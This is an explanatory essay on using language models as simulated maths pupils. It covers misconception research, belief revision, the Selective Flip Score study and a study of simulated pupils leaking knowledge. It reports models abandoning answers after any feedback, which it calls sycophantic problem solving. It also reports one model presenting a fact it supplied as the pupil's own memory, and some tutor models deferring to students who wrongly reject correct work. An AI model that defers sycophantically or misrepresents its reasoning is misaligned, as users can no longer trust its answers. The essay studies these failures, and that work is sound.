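Psychologists disagree about how coherent people's misconceptions are. Stella Vosniadou argues that children build narrow but fairly coherent theories. In her 1992 study with William Brewer, 60 children answered questions about the shape of the Earth, and 49 of them each answered consistently with a single model. Some of these models were wrong, such as a hollow sphere with people living on flat ground inside it. Andrea diSessa thinks that people's untaught knowledge of physics consists of many small pieces, such as the idea that more effort gives more result, and that each situation activates only some of these pieces.

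The two views lead to different predictions about how a pupil will answer a second question on the same topic. If the pupil has a coherent theory, the same misconception should appear even when the wording and setting change. If the pupil has fragments of knowledge, a new setting can produce a different answer even though the pupil has learned nothing in between.

Schoenfeld describes experiments by John Clement, Jack Lochhead and Elliot Soloway that partly support both views. They asked college students to write an equation for "there are six times as many students as professors", using S and P. The right answer is S = 6P, but 37% got it wrong, and around 70% got three similar problems wrong. Across the four problems, more than four fifths of the wrong answers attached the numbers to the wrong letters, as in 6S = P. These errors are as regular as those from a subtraction misconception. But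 in another experiment, only nine of 17 engineers with at least ten years' experience wrote a correct equation relating sandwich buyers to hamburger buyers. The next day, all 17 correctly wrote a short computer program to calculate the number of beer drinkers from the number of people drinking spirits.

The engineers may have thought about the first problem overnight, though nobody had discussed it with them. More likely, writing a program led them to think about calculating one number from another, while writing an equation led them to translate the sentence word by word. Their error depended on the format, which fits diSessa's view better. Children's subtraction errors could well depend on the format too. A child who writes 134 for 264 - 138 might still give the right change in a shop.

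Yuan and colleagues require a simulated pupil to show a misconception wherever it is relevant. That rule is sensible for column subtraction on paper, but many real pupils would not meet it across word problems, coins and mental arithmetic. So a correct answer in a new format is weaker evidence that the simulated pupil is re-solving the problem than a correct answer to another problem of the same kind would be.

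### What people do with contrary evidence

So far nobody has told the pupil that anything is wrong. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The role of anomalous data in knowledge acquisition*, studied how scientists and science students respond to data that contradict what they believe, and distinguish seven responses. Suppose the teacher shows the subtracting pupil that 134 + 138 is 272, when it should be 264. The seven responses might then look like this:

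| Response | What the pupil might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Go on to the next problem |
| Reject them | Say that the teacher added wrongly |
| Exclude them | Say that this is adding, and the lesson is about taking away |
| Hold them in abeyance | Admit that it is odd, and keep the method for now |
| Reinterpret them | Decide that the method is fine and that a digit was miscopied |
| Change something peripheral | Decide that the method works except when there is an 8 at the bottom |
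| Change the theory | Accept that taking the smaller digit from the larger is wrong |

The pupil gives up the old belief only in the last response, and even that doesn't give them a way to solve the problem. Chinn and Brewer's earlier paper, *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (1992), documents each response with cases from the history of science and from psychology, so the first six aren't limited to stubborn children.

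Their framework may not fully apply to arithmetic, because it assumes the person has a theory to protect. VanLehn points out that most pupils treat written arithmetic as arbitrary symbol-pushing. A pupil who never had a reason for swapping the digits has little to defend and might drop the method at the first objection. But that pupil would still not know how to do 4 - 8 and would have to improvise another method.

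### "That is wrong" and an explanation

VanLehn's account of learning makes the same distinction between losing a method and gaining one. Pupils taking a test have no help, so they repair an impasse with whatever they know, which rarely leads to a correct solution. In class, a teacher can show the pupil the next few steps. VanLehn suggests that the pupil generalises these steps and adds them to the procedure where it broke down. He calls this part of the theory mostly speculation and had not yet simulated it on a computer, but it explains why the content of the feedback should matter. Telling the pupil that 134 is wrong may create a new impasse, which the pupil can get past if shown how to turn one ten into ten ones.

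Experiments on feedback suggest the same thing. *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) combined the results of 40 studies. Telling learners only whether an answer was right barely improved later results, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Giving them the correct answer improved results by 0.32, and explanations or similar help by 0.49. These averages cover many subjects and measure later performance, so they can't be converted into the share of pupils who would correct 134 on the spot.

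A correction may also wear off. In *The Hypercorrection Effect Persists Over a Week, but High-Confidence Errors Return* (2011), Butler, Fazio and Marsh gave people the correct answers to science questions they had got wrong. People were more likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about, both immediately and a week later. But when they failed to correct an error after a week, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer if they had been confident in it at first, so the old belief had evidently not disappeared.

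Stacey and Steinle found, however, that students who reached expertise in decimals almost always kept it, even if they were only following memorised rules. The child on VanLehn's test, who borrowed correctly twice and then stopped, had never reached expertise. A simulated pupil who answers one problem correctly after an explanation and gets the next one wrong may therefore be realistic, but a relapse after weeks of correct work would be harder to explain.

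### How much a belief should change

People's actual reactions are one standard, and another is how a reasonable person ought to react. The best-known formal theory of belief revision is that of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what a person believes as a set of sentences *K*. To accept a new sentence *p* that contradicts *K*, the person first gives up enough to stop believing that *p* is false, and then adds *p*:

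*K* * *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Here * means revising, ÷ means giving up a belief, + means adding one and ¬*p* means "not *p*". Under the principle of minimal change, a person gives up no more than consistency requires. Suppose the pupil believes that the method is right and that there was no slip in applying it, and so concludes that the answer is 63. If the pupil accepts the teacher's statement that 63 is wrong, they must also give up one of the first two beliefs. Logic alone doesn't determine which; in the theory, that depends on how firmly the person holds each belief. A pupil who is surer of the method than of having worked carefully should suspect a slip first.

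The theory assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so a pupil who knew the basic facts about tens and ones would already believe that 182 - 125 is 57. Real children don't draw all these conclusions. The theory also assumes that people always accept the new sentence, but a pupil may sometimes have good reason to doubt the teacher.

Bayesian updating can represent that doubt, since it works with degrees of confidence. For a hypothesis *H* and new evidence *E*, the rule is

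P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Suppose the pupil has just answered 63 and gives an 80% chance to having used a good method without a slip, 10% to a good method with a slip, and 10% to a bad method. To keep the example simple, 63 is right only in the first case. The pupil also thinks that the teacher says "that is wrong" about 95% of wrong answers and, by mistake, about 5% of right ones. The overall chance of hearing "that is wrong" is then

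P(*E*) = 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.23

and the chance that 63 is right after all falls to 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. The last column below shows what happens if the pupil then checks the work and rules out a slip.

| Possibility | Before | After "that is wrong" | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good method, no slip | 80% | 17% | 30% |
| Good method, slip | 10% | 41% | 0% |
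| Bad method | 10% | 41% | 70% |

The teacher's remark reduces confidence in the answer much more than confidence in the method, which falls from 90% to about 59%, so checking the work is a sensible first reaction. If the check gives 63 again, the pupil should seriously doubt the method. But none of this is evidence for 57 in particular. If the pupil can think of ten other answers and has no reason to prefer any of them, 57 gets a tenth of the 70% probability that 63 is wrong, or 7%. Even complete trust in the teacher would raise it only to 10%.

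A pupil who has never thought of turning a ten into ten ones hasn't given that method any probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. The teacher has to introduce the method by explaining borrowing before the pupil can come to believe in it, and this calculation can't represent that step.

After a bare "that is wrong", the pupil might reasonably repeat 63 with less conviction, ask what is wrong with it, or try writing 0 in the ones column and get 60. Any of these would be sensible behavior from a simulated pupil. A jump to 57 is more suspicious, but some real pupils would make it, because they had only made a slip or because the remark reminded them of a half-forgotten lesson on borrowing. The subtraction tests can't show how many would, since the children worked without feedback. Do and colleagues' Selective Flip Score doesn't depend on the assumption that none would,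 because it compares flips after feedback on the true misconception with flips after other feedback.

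## Testing revision with relevant and irrelevant feedback

A simulated pupil who changes 63 to 57 after a good explanation may have responded to the explanation, or may have been ready to drop the answer after any objection. We can't tell which from a single reply, so Do and colleagues present the same mistake to the simulator in three separate conversations and change only the teacher's comment.

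### Three comments on one mistake

Each test item has a problem, a wrong answer and the misconception behind that answer. For the subtracting pupil, the problem would be 182 - 125, the wrong answer 63 and the misconception the smaller-from-larger procedure. The simulator receives the problem and the wrong answer, but not the misconception, along with a short instruction to play a student learning maths who believes the answer is correct. The teacher then comments on the answer and asks, "So what do you think the answer is?"

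In the table, the first two comments are invented, while the third is the wording that Do and colleagues used every time.

| Feedback | What it addresses | Example for the answer 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The misconception behind the answer | "You took the 2 away from the 5. We have to take the bottom digit from the top one, even when the top one is smaller." |
| Misaligned | A different misconception from the same area of maths | "When you borrow from the next column, remember that its digit goes down by one." |
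| Generic | Nothing except that the answer is wrong | "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote the targeted and misaligned comments. The instructions for both were the same except for the description of the misconception. Each comment had to explain in one to three sentences why the approach was wrong, without solving the problem or revealing the answer. The two kinds of comment should therefore be similar in tone and detail, and differ mainly in whether the explanation fits the pupil's misconception.

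Formally, the simulator *S* writes a reply *y* based on the problem *q*, the wrong answer *a* and the feedback *f*, and the test then extracts the new answer *a*′:

*y* ~ *S*(· | *q*, *a*, *f*),  *a*′ = Extract(*y*)

The reply is free text, so the pupil's final answer has to be extracted from it. Do and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as the LLM judge for this step. They gave it the problem, the correct answer, the pupil's answer, the teacher's comment and the reply, and it assigned the reply to one of six classes.

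| Class | Pupil's final answer | How the pupil gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flip | 57 | Engages with the comment or explains the correction |
| Sycophantic flip | 57 | Accepts the correction without engaging with it |
| Different wrong | Another wrong answer, such as 60 | Any route |
| Constructive pushback | 63 | Defends the method, or asks what is wrong with it |
| Passive maintain | 63 | Repeats the answer without reasoning about the comment |
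| Confusion | None that is clear | Expresses doubt or gives a muddled reply |

Only the first two classes count as flips. A pupil who goes from 63 to 60 has given up the answer but has not flipped, which makes sense because 60 could come from the same gap in knowledge. But all six classes are still needed, because a simulator that abandoned its answer after every comment and never found the right one would have the same flip rate as one that never changed its answer.

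### The Selective Flip Score

Let F_T, F_M and F_G be the shares of problems on which the simulator flips after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

It ranges from -1 to 1. Three invented simulators show how it behaves:

| Simulator | F_T | F_M | F_G | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Never flips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
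| Selective | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The selective pupil gets 0.90 − (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.75. The other two pupils both score 0, and neither would be useful to a teacher, because one changes its mind after any feedback and the other never does. So a score near 0 shows that the simulator isn't selective, but the flip rates are needed to tell whether it changes its mind too readily or not readily enough.

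### Seven models and two sets of problems

Do and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters (weights) on two sets of about 1,000 problems each. The "Malrule" set comes from *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026), which implements 101 documented misconceptions as procedures that a computer can run, much as Brown and Burton did for subtraction. The wrong answer to each problem in this set therefore follows from a known procedure. The other set consists of multiple-choice questions from Eedi, where annotators have linked wrong options to misconceptions. For these questions, the misaligned feedback addresses the misconception behind another wrong option of the same question.

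These are the results with the basic prompt. The flip rates are for the Malrule problems.

| Model | F_T | F_M | F_G | SFS, Malrule | SFS, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
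| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Every model behaved much more like the simulator that always flips than like the one that never does. The five Qwen and GPT-OSS models gave the correct answer at least 92% of the time, whatever the teacher said. The Llama models flipped less often, but not much more selectively.

A second, "reflective" prompt also asked the simulated student to consider whether the feedback related to how they had approached the problem. It made little difference. The highest of all 28 scores was 0.14, which both Llama models reached on Malrule with the reflective prompt. No Qwen or GPT-OSS model scored above 0.02 with either prompt.

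### Relevance or detail

The score combines two comparisons, which become visible when it is rewritten:

SFS = (F_T − F_M) + (F_M − F_G) / 2

The first term is the effect of relevance, which is how much more often the simulator flips when the explanation fits the misconception than when it fits a different one. The second term is half the effect of detail, where the effect of detail is how much more often the simulator flips after a specific but wrong diagnosis than after a bare "try again". The first term should be large for a simulated pupil. The second has little to do with whether the pupil holds a belief, because neither comment addresses that belief.

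For Llama 3.3 70B on Malrule with the basic prompt, the calculation is

(0.91 − 0.89) + (0.89 − 0.73) / 2 = 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10

So four fifths of the best Malrule score with this prompt comes from the detail in the feedback. The same calculation for all the Llama results shows what the reflective prompt did. (The sums can differ by 0.01 from the published scores because the published flip rates are rounded.)

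| Model and problems | Prompt | Relevance | Half of detail | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, Malrule | Basic | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 70B, Malrule | Reflective | 0.02 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| 8B, Malrule | Basic | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 8B, Malrule | Reflective | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 70B, Eedi | Basic | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 70B, Eedi | Reflective | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8B, Eedi | Basic | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
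| 8B, Eedi | Reflective | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The prompt was meant to increase the effect of relevance, but in all four comparisons it increased the effect of detail, mostly because the models flipped less often after the generic comment. The effect of relevance rose by 0.01 in one comparison, stayed the same in another and fell in the other two.

Do and colleagues suggest that the weaker models react to a superficial similarity between the misaligned comment and the problem. The comments may also help a model that subtracts unreliably, since a reminder about borrowing could be useful even if it is meant for a pupil with a different problem. Under either explanation, the model isn't checking the comment against a belief of its own.

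A developer who uses the score as a target should examine the two terms separately, because a simulator that flips after every detailed comment and never after a generic one would score 1 − (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 even if it ignored relevance. Do and colleagues also trained simulators on a reward proportional to SFS, so their training would reward this behaviour too.

### Re-solving and sycophancy

The generic comment gives no information about the right answer except that it isn't 63. GPT-OSS-120B still reaches the correct answer on 93% of the Malrule problems, so it must be using its own ability to do the maths. Luck can't explain the Eedi results either, because guessing among the three remaining options would succeed a third of the time, and the model flipped on 97% of the Eedi problems after generic feedback.

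In one published example, the wording of the reply shows that the model re-solved the problem. The problem is to solve |*x* + 1| = -14 for *x*, and the student has answered 13. There is no solution, because an absolute value can't be negative. The targeted comment points this out. The misaligned comment warns against splitting up the expression between the bars, which this student didn't do. Qwen3 80B Thinking finds that there is no solution in both cases, and after the misaligned comment it writes that it "totally forgot that absolute value can never be negative". Nobody had mentioned that fact in this version of the conversation, so the model supplied it and presented it as something the student had remembered.

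Do and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic problem solving. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with the person they are talking to, even when that person is wrong. Sycophantic flips, with replies such as "Oh, you're right, it's 57", were rare, particularly in the stronger models. Nearly all the flips were correct flips and came with a plausible explanation of the mistake.

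This is partly because capable models tend to show their working. The judge's instructions probably matter too, since they count a reply as a correct flip if it either engages with the feedback or explains the correction. A model that ignores the teacher's diagnosis and solves the problem from scratch, with steps, meets the second condition. The reply about absolute values was labeled a correct flip even though it didn't use the misaligned comment. So the rarity of sycophantic flips doesn't show that the models used the teacher's feedback.

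It also leaves open why they started to re-solve the problem. They may defer to the teacher's verdict that the answer is wrong and then work out a new one, or they may tend to give the right answer as soon as anyone asks again. The protocol can't separate these explanations because the teacher is always right that the answer is wrong, so deference and mathematical knowledge both lead to 57.

Two further conditions would separate them. In the first, the teacher gives no verdict and only asks the pupil for the answer again. A model that moves from 63 to 57 is then re-solving the problem without any pressure. This condition, which the protocol doesn't include, would also be the most direct test of persistence. In the second, the teacher wrongly rejects a correct answer, such as 62 for 187 - 125. A deferential model would abandon 62, while one that relies on its own calculation would keep it.

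*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, applied the second idea to recent models. It covers statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. The models received a correct solution from a student who insisted that it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work in 98.5% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 96.5%, but GLM-5.3-Flash in only 46.5%. Models' resistance to the student was only loosely related to their ability to solve the problems. These models were playing tutors, and a model playing a child may well be more deferential. Still, the result suggests that deference and ability vary separately, so two simulators could both have an SFS of 0 for different reasons and need different remedies.

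### Letting the pupil explain first

A single line with a wrong answer may not be enough to commit the model to that answer. Do and colleagues tested this with a two-turn version. The model first explains in one sentence why it chose the wrong answer, and the teacher then comments with that explanation still in the transcript.

A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated whether each explanation was coherent and matched the misconception. Several models, especially the stronger ones, did well and could explain in the pupil's voice how the mistake had come about. But their SFS stayed about as low as before, because they gave up the explanation as soon as the teacher objected. The weakest models became less stable. Qwen3 4B, whose explanations scored below 50% on average, gave more new wrong answers and more confused replies than in the one-turn version.

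This is the study's best evidence that models have trouble keeping a belief, not only working out which belief to have. In the strong models' conversations, the transcript already contained a statement of the misconception when the feedback arrived, but that statement didn't determine what the model did next.

### Are better solvers worse pupils?

Do and colleagues report a strong negative relation between a model's ability and its SFS. They measure ability by F_G, the flip rate after generic feedback, reasoning that a model that finds the answer without help must be good at the problem. But F_G also counts negatively in SFS, so if two models differ only in F_G, the one with the higher F_G has the lower SFS by definition. High flip rates also cap the score. With F_M and F_G both at 0.95, SFS can't exceed 0.05.

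Chen and colleagues separately measured the same seven models' accuracy by asking them to solve MalruleLib problems directly. The Malrule scores with the basic prompt have a correlation of about -0.93 with F_G but only -0.09 with this separate measure. This comparison could miss a real relation, because it includes only seven models and their accuracies all lie between 64% and 70%. Still, the negative relation depends heavily on the choice of F_G. Do and colleagues also write that the "Thinking" version of Qwen3 80B is less sensitive to feedback than the ordinary one, though both versions have an SFS of 0.01 in all four settings.

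When measured separately, GPT-OSS-120B solved 65% of the problems directly, but it reached the right answer on 93% after someone told it that one particular answer was wrong. Errors by the judge can hardly explain the gap, because the judge would have had to count four out of five failures as flips (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.93). The two studies used different samples of problems, and Chen and colleagues compared answers by automatic matching, which may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Whatever the reason, the 65% probably understates what the model can do.

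### How precise the score is

The same problems appear in all three conditions, so each problem *i* has its own score:

*d*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ − (*M*ᵢ + *G*ᵢ) / 2

where *T*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ are 1 if the simulator flipped and 0 if it didn't. SFS is the average of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of problems. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

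That calculation needs the results for each problem. With only the published flip rates, one can treat the three conditions as independent, which gives

SE² = [F_T(1 − F_T) + F_M(1 − F_M)/4 + F_G(1 − F_G)/4] / *n*

For Llama 3.3 70B on Malrule, the part in square brackets is about 0.156. Do and colleagues don't state how many problems they used to calculate their flip rates. They built 1,000 problems for Malrule and set aside 210 of them for testing trained simulators, so the table gives results for both 210 and 1,000 problems.

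| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval, *n* = 1,000 | 95% interval, *n* = 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFS | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Relevance, F_T − F_M | 0.02 | -0.01 to 0.05 | -0.04 to 0.08 |

The overall score is clearly above zero, but relevance might have no effect. The results for individual problems could change this conclusion. If, out of 1,000 problems, the model flipped on 20 after targeted but not after misaligned feedback, and behaved the same way on all the others, the interval for relevance would narrow to 0.01 to 0.03, which excludes zero. Problems that involve the same misconception also resemble one another, so resampling whole misconceptions with all their problems would be safer than treating the problems as independent.

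None of this changes the main result. Even with 210 problems, the upper end of the interval for GPT-OSS-120B would be only about 0.06, far below the invented selective pupil's 0.75.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge that misreads replies affects the score in a different way, and more data won't help. Suppose it recognises a share *q*₁ of the real flips and a share *q*₀ of the replies that aren't flips. If the true flip rate is *θ*, the measured rate will be

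*p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)

If the judge is equally reliable in all three conditions, the last term cancels out of SFS, and the measured score is the true score multiplied by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. With both values at 0.95, a true SFS of 0.50 would be measured as 0.45. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct for this by estimating *q*₀ and *q*₁ from human-labelled replies and then calculating *θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

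Errors that differ between conditions are worse, because they can change the sign of SFS. Suppose a simulator flips on 82% of problems after targeted feedback and on 80% after each of the other comments, so its true SFS is 0.02. The judge recognises 95% of flips in every condition. It recognises 95% of non-flips after targeted feedback but only 75% after the other comments, perhaps because a vague reply to a vague comment is harder to classify. The measured flip rates are then 0.79 and 0.81, which gives an SFS of -0.02. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. A judge was much less reliable on one model's biology answers than on another's, and a correction that assumed equal reliability gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

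In Do and colleagues' test, the judge sees the teacher's comment, so its errors could easily depend on the condition. But when a simulator truly flips 95% of the time, the judge can only miscount the remaining 5% as flips, and any flips it misses would make the true rate higher than the measured one. Judge errors could therefore hide or create a difference of 0.02, but they could not make a strongly selective simulator look like one that flips on nearly everything. To measure the small differences, people should label a sample of replies from each condition separately. A few dozen won't be enough. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, with a fairly unreliable judge, it takes about 200 labelled replies to bring the interval for a single rate below 0.1.

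### What the simulator was never told

The most important objection is that the prompt states that the simulator answered 63, but not why. The same prompt would fit a pupil who only misread a digit and should correct the answer after "try again". To behave as the test requires, a model has to infer the misconception from one wrong answer, adopt it, and keep it under pressure. A score of 0 doesn't show which of these steps failed.

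MalruleLib gives some idea of how hard the inference is. Chen and colleagues showed models a student's wrong answer to one problem and asked them to predict the same student's answer to another. GPT-OSS-120B predicted correctly 77% of the time when the second problem had the same form and 57% when the form changed. Llama 3.1 8B was correct 25% and 18% of the time. Failure to work out the misconception could therefore explain a good part of the small Llama model's low SFS. It's a much weaker explanation for GPT-OSS-120B, as the two-turn results also suggest, because that model can often identify the procedure when asked and still flipped on 94% of the problems after misaligned feedback.

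However, a model that can infer a misconception when told to look for one won't necessarily do so unprompted. Do and colleagues conclude that the failure is "intrinsic to prompting-based simulation", but two similar prompts and a two-turn variant aren't enough to support that. They show that a wrong answer and an instruction to act naturally don't produce a stable misconception. A prompt that spells out the misconception might do better.

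It might also have surprisingly little effect. When Chen and colleagues described a misconception to the models and asked them to apply it, GPT-OSS-120B gave the answer that follows from the misconception 49% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 7%. Worked examples of the mistake tended to help more than descriptions. A fair test would therefore describe the smaller-from-larger procedure and include a worked example. It would also check that the simulator answers 264 - 138 with 134 before the teacher says anything, because a simulator that fails this check has no misconception to revise.

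The same test could include a second profile, in which the pupil can borrow but misread 182 as 188. Both pupils first answer 63. After "try again", the careless pupil should usually change the answer, and the pupil with the misconception should usually keep it. If the model changes its answer equally often with both profiles, the description does not influence how it revises, and the objection about the prompt no longer applies.

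### Real pupils, longer lessons and human teachers

Do and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows what SFS a class of real children would get. It would certainly not be 1, because learners often fail to benefit from a correct explanation, and some who have only made a slip correct it when told just that their answer is wrong. If children flipped on 40% of problems after targeted feedback, 15% after misaligned feedback and 15% after generic feedback, their SFS would be 0.25, and a simulator with an SFS of 0.75 would be unrealistically responsive to targeted feedback.

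Without a comparison with real pupils, we can't say how far the simulators differ from them. For the two to match, children who consistently get borrowing wrong would have to solve over 90% of such problems after hearing only that they had made a mistake, which seems unlikely. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* recommends comparing how long misconceptions persist, and how learners recover from them, in simulated and real students. For this protocol, researchers could diagnose pupils with a written test and then assign each of them at random to one kind of feedback. A child can't hear all three comments on the same mistake without remembering the earlier ones, so researchers would have to compare different children and would need a larger sample.

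The conversations have only one comment and one reply, or two replies in the longer version, which is too short to show whether a belief survives ten turns about something else or whether a new belief lasts until the next problem. This makes good scores less conclusive than bad ones. A simulator that abandons its misconception at the first objection has already failed, but one with a high SFS might still drift back to correct subtraction without any feedback, or answer 57 after the explanation and then return to its misconception and answer 134 on the next problem. Adding unrelated turns before the feedback and a new problem after it would test for both.

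Models also wrote the feedback, and a misaligned comment may be more helpful than intended. For example, the invented comment about borrowing is a wrong diagnosis for a pupil who never borrows, but that pupil could still learn from it that borrowing exists. The problem could be worse with the Eedi questions, where both misconceptions belong to the same question. This unintended help would raise F_M and make the simulators look less sensitive to relevance than they are. It can't explain the flips after generic feedback, which always had the same wording. Teachers could check the comments by judging which misconception each one addresses, without knowing the condition.

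GPT-OSS-120B wrote the comments, labelled the replies and was one of the simulators. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* lists this kind of circularity as a hazard of simulated students and recommends using different models and human checks. Here it probably matters most for the six classes, which require a judgement about whether a pupil has really engaged with a comment. The main result doesn't depend on GPT-OSS-120B judging its own replies, because the other six models produced much the same pattern of flips, with the Llama models only slightly more selective.

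### Newer models and follow-up experiments

All seven models are old by the standards of December 2026, and there seems to be no published SFS for any current leading model. Yang and colleagues measured something similar in GPT-5.4, which they prompted to play individual students. Their measure, "guidance responsiveness", is the share of wrong answers that the simulator corrects after relevant guidance, which corresponds roughly to F_T. In maths, GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 overall, with 0.81 when the tutor explained the error and about 0.66 when the tutor asked leading questions or explained the underlying principle. A simulator that always flipped would get a perfect score, and they report no rates for irrelevant guidance, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.4 was selective.

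The closest follow-up is by Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026), in *AdaTutor*. They gave a simulated student an external record of which skills it had mastered, lacked or misunderstood. After each comment from the tutor, one call to the model updates the record, and a second call writes the student's reply from it. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, which is older than most of those in the original experiment. They took 40 maths word problems, half of them with a gap in the student's knowledge and half with a misconception, and tried five kinds of feedback on each:

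| Feedback | Cases in which the recorded skill changed |
|---|---|
| Addresses the gap or misconception | 40 of 40 |
| Only asks the student to try again | 0 of 40 |
| Unrelated to the problem | 0 of 40 |
| Addresses a different skill | 0 of 40 |
| Gives the final answer without the method | 0 of 40 |

The student is perfectly selective in these results, but the prompt for the updating step tells the model to leave the record alone after praise, a request to retry, irrelevant feedback or a bare answer. The zeros therefore show that the model can recognise these kinds of feedback and follow the rule, which is useful but isn't the same as having a belief that resists them. The sample is also small enough that, even with no changes in 40 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Ambati and colleagues didn't run the same model with an ordinary prompt, so the experiment can't show how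 much the record helped.

Two of their additions would strengthen the original protocol. When the tutor gave away the answer, the student repeated it correctly in 82.5% of cases. When the researchers removed the answer and asked again, with the record unchanged, accuracy was 7.5%. They also gave the student 300 new problems that needed the same skills, without the earlier conversation. Accuracy was 5.0% with the original record and 67.7% with the one updated after relevant feedback. A changed answer on the original problem could come from copying the answer or re-solving the problem, but on the new problems the student had to use what the record listed as learned.

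## Replaying teaching conversations to find leaked knowledge

In Do and colleagues' test, nobody tells the simulator which misconception it is supposed to have, and the conversation ends after one or two replies. Xu and colleagues studied simulated pupils that had detailed knowledge profiles and talked at length with real teachers. They examined where the pupils departed from their profiles in 130 of these conversations, which contained 3,339 pupil replies. They then put several models into the same situations to see how often the departures recurred.

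### Two kinds of leakage

Raphael, the subtracting pupil, is one of three characters. Cecilia is a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number comes first, and she doesn't know that 6 + 2 and 2 + 6 are equal. Caleb, a fifth-grader, has concluded that a mystery powder is baking soda after testing five of its properties and comparing them all with those of six known substances. He thinks every property matters equally, so he shouldn't realise that fewer tests would have been enough. GPT-4o played Cecilia, and GPT-5.3-chat played Raphael and Caleb.

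Human annotators had already marked the replies that broke a profile. Xu and colleagues sorted these violations with the help of four LLM judges, and distinguish two ways in which a pupil can be too competent:

- **Knowledge leakage** means that the pupil shows knowledge or uses a procedure that the profile rules out. A teacher asks Raphael how many apples are left if someone takes 30 from 325, and he says 295. His own procedure gives 315.
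- **Metacognition leakage** means that the pupil shows an awareness of their own mistake, or learns something, when the profile rules this out. A teacher offers a hint, and Raphael replies that he went wrong "by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time". He is supposed to think that he is doing it right.

| Scenario | Pupil's replies | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
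|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (Cecilia) | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction (Raphael) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery powder (Caleb) | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The percentages are shares of the violations, not of all replies. The other violations include under-competence, where the pupil fails at something the profile says they can do. Raphael, for example, should answer 150 when a teacher asks him to take 70 from 120, so "I don't know" is a violation. Xu and colleagues call over-competence the main problem in all three scenarios. This is clearly true of Raphael and Caleb, but the two kinds of leakage together make up at most 44% of Cecilia's violations.

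Knowledge leakage was about five times as common as metacognition leakage in every scenario. Teachers may have asked more questions about arithmetic than about what Raphael thought of his own work. Xu and colleagues point out that they didn't control for this, so the difference doesn't show that knowledge leakage is harder to prevent.

Some of the leaks might be realistic. A real child's errors may depend on the format of the problem, and the question about apples isn't column subtraction on paper. The study measures only whether the simulated pupil follows the profile.

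### Four ways to replay a conversation

For the second part of the study, Xu and colleagues selected cases of leakage from the subtraction and science conversations. Each case has a trigger, the teacher's message just before the pupil's bad reply. They gave a model the trigger and the pupil's profile, and varied what they included from the earlier conversation.

| Condition | What the model receives besides the profile | GPT-5.3-chat, subtraction | GPT-5.3-chat, science |
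|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Only the trigger | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| History in the system prompt | The earlier conversation as part of the instructions, then the trigger | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| History as real turns | The same conversation as a sequence of messages, then the trigger | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Regenerated history | A new version of the conversation in which the model itself wrote all the pupil's replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

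The percentages are recurrence rates, meaning the share of new replies that again broke the profile. Any violation counts, even if it differs from the original one.

The question-alone condition tests whether the profile is enough to keep the model in role on a difficult question with no earlier conversation. Some triggers make no sense by themselves, so GPT-5 rewrote them. For example, it removed the opening words from "Ok. So did the weight help you eliminate the options?" If the question was still unclear, GPT-5 could add a few of the teacher's earlier questions, but no facts or answers.

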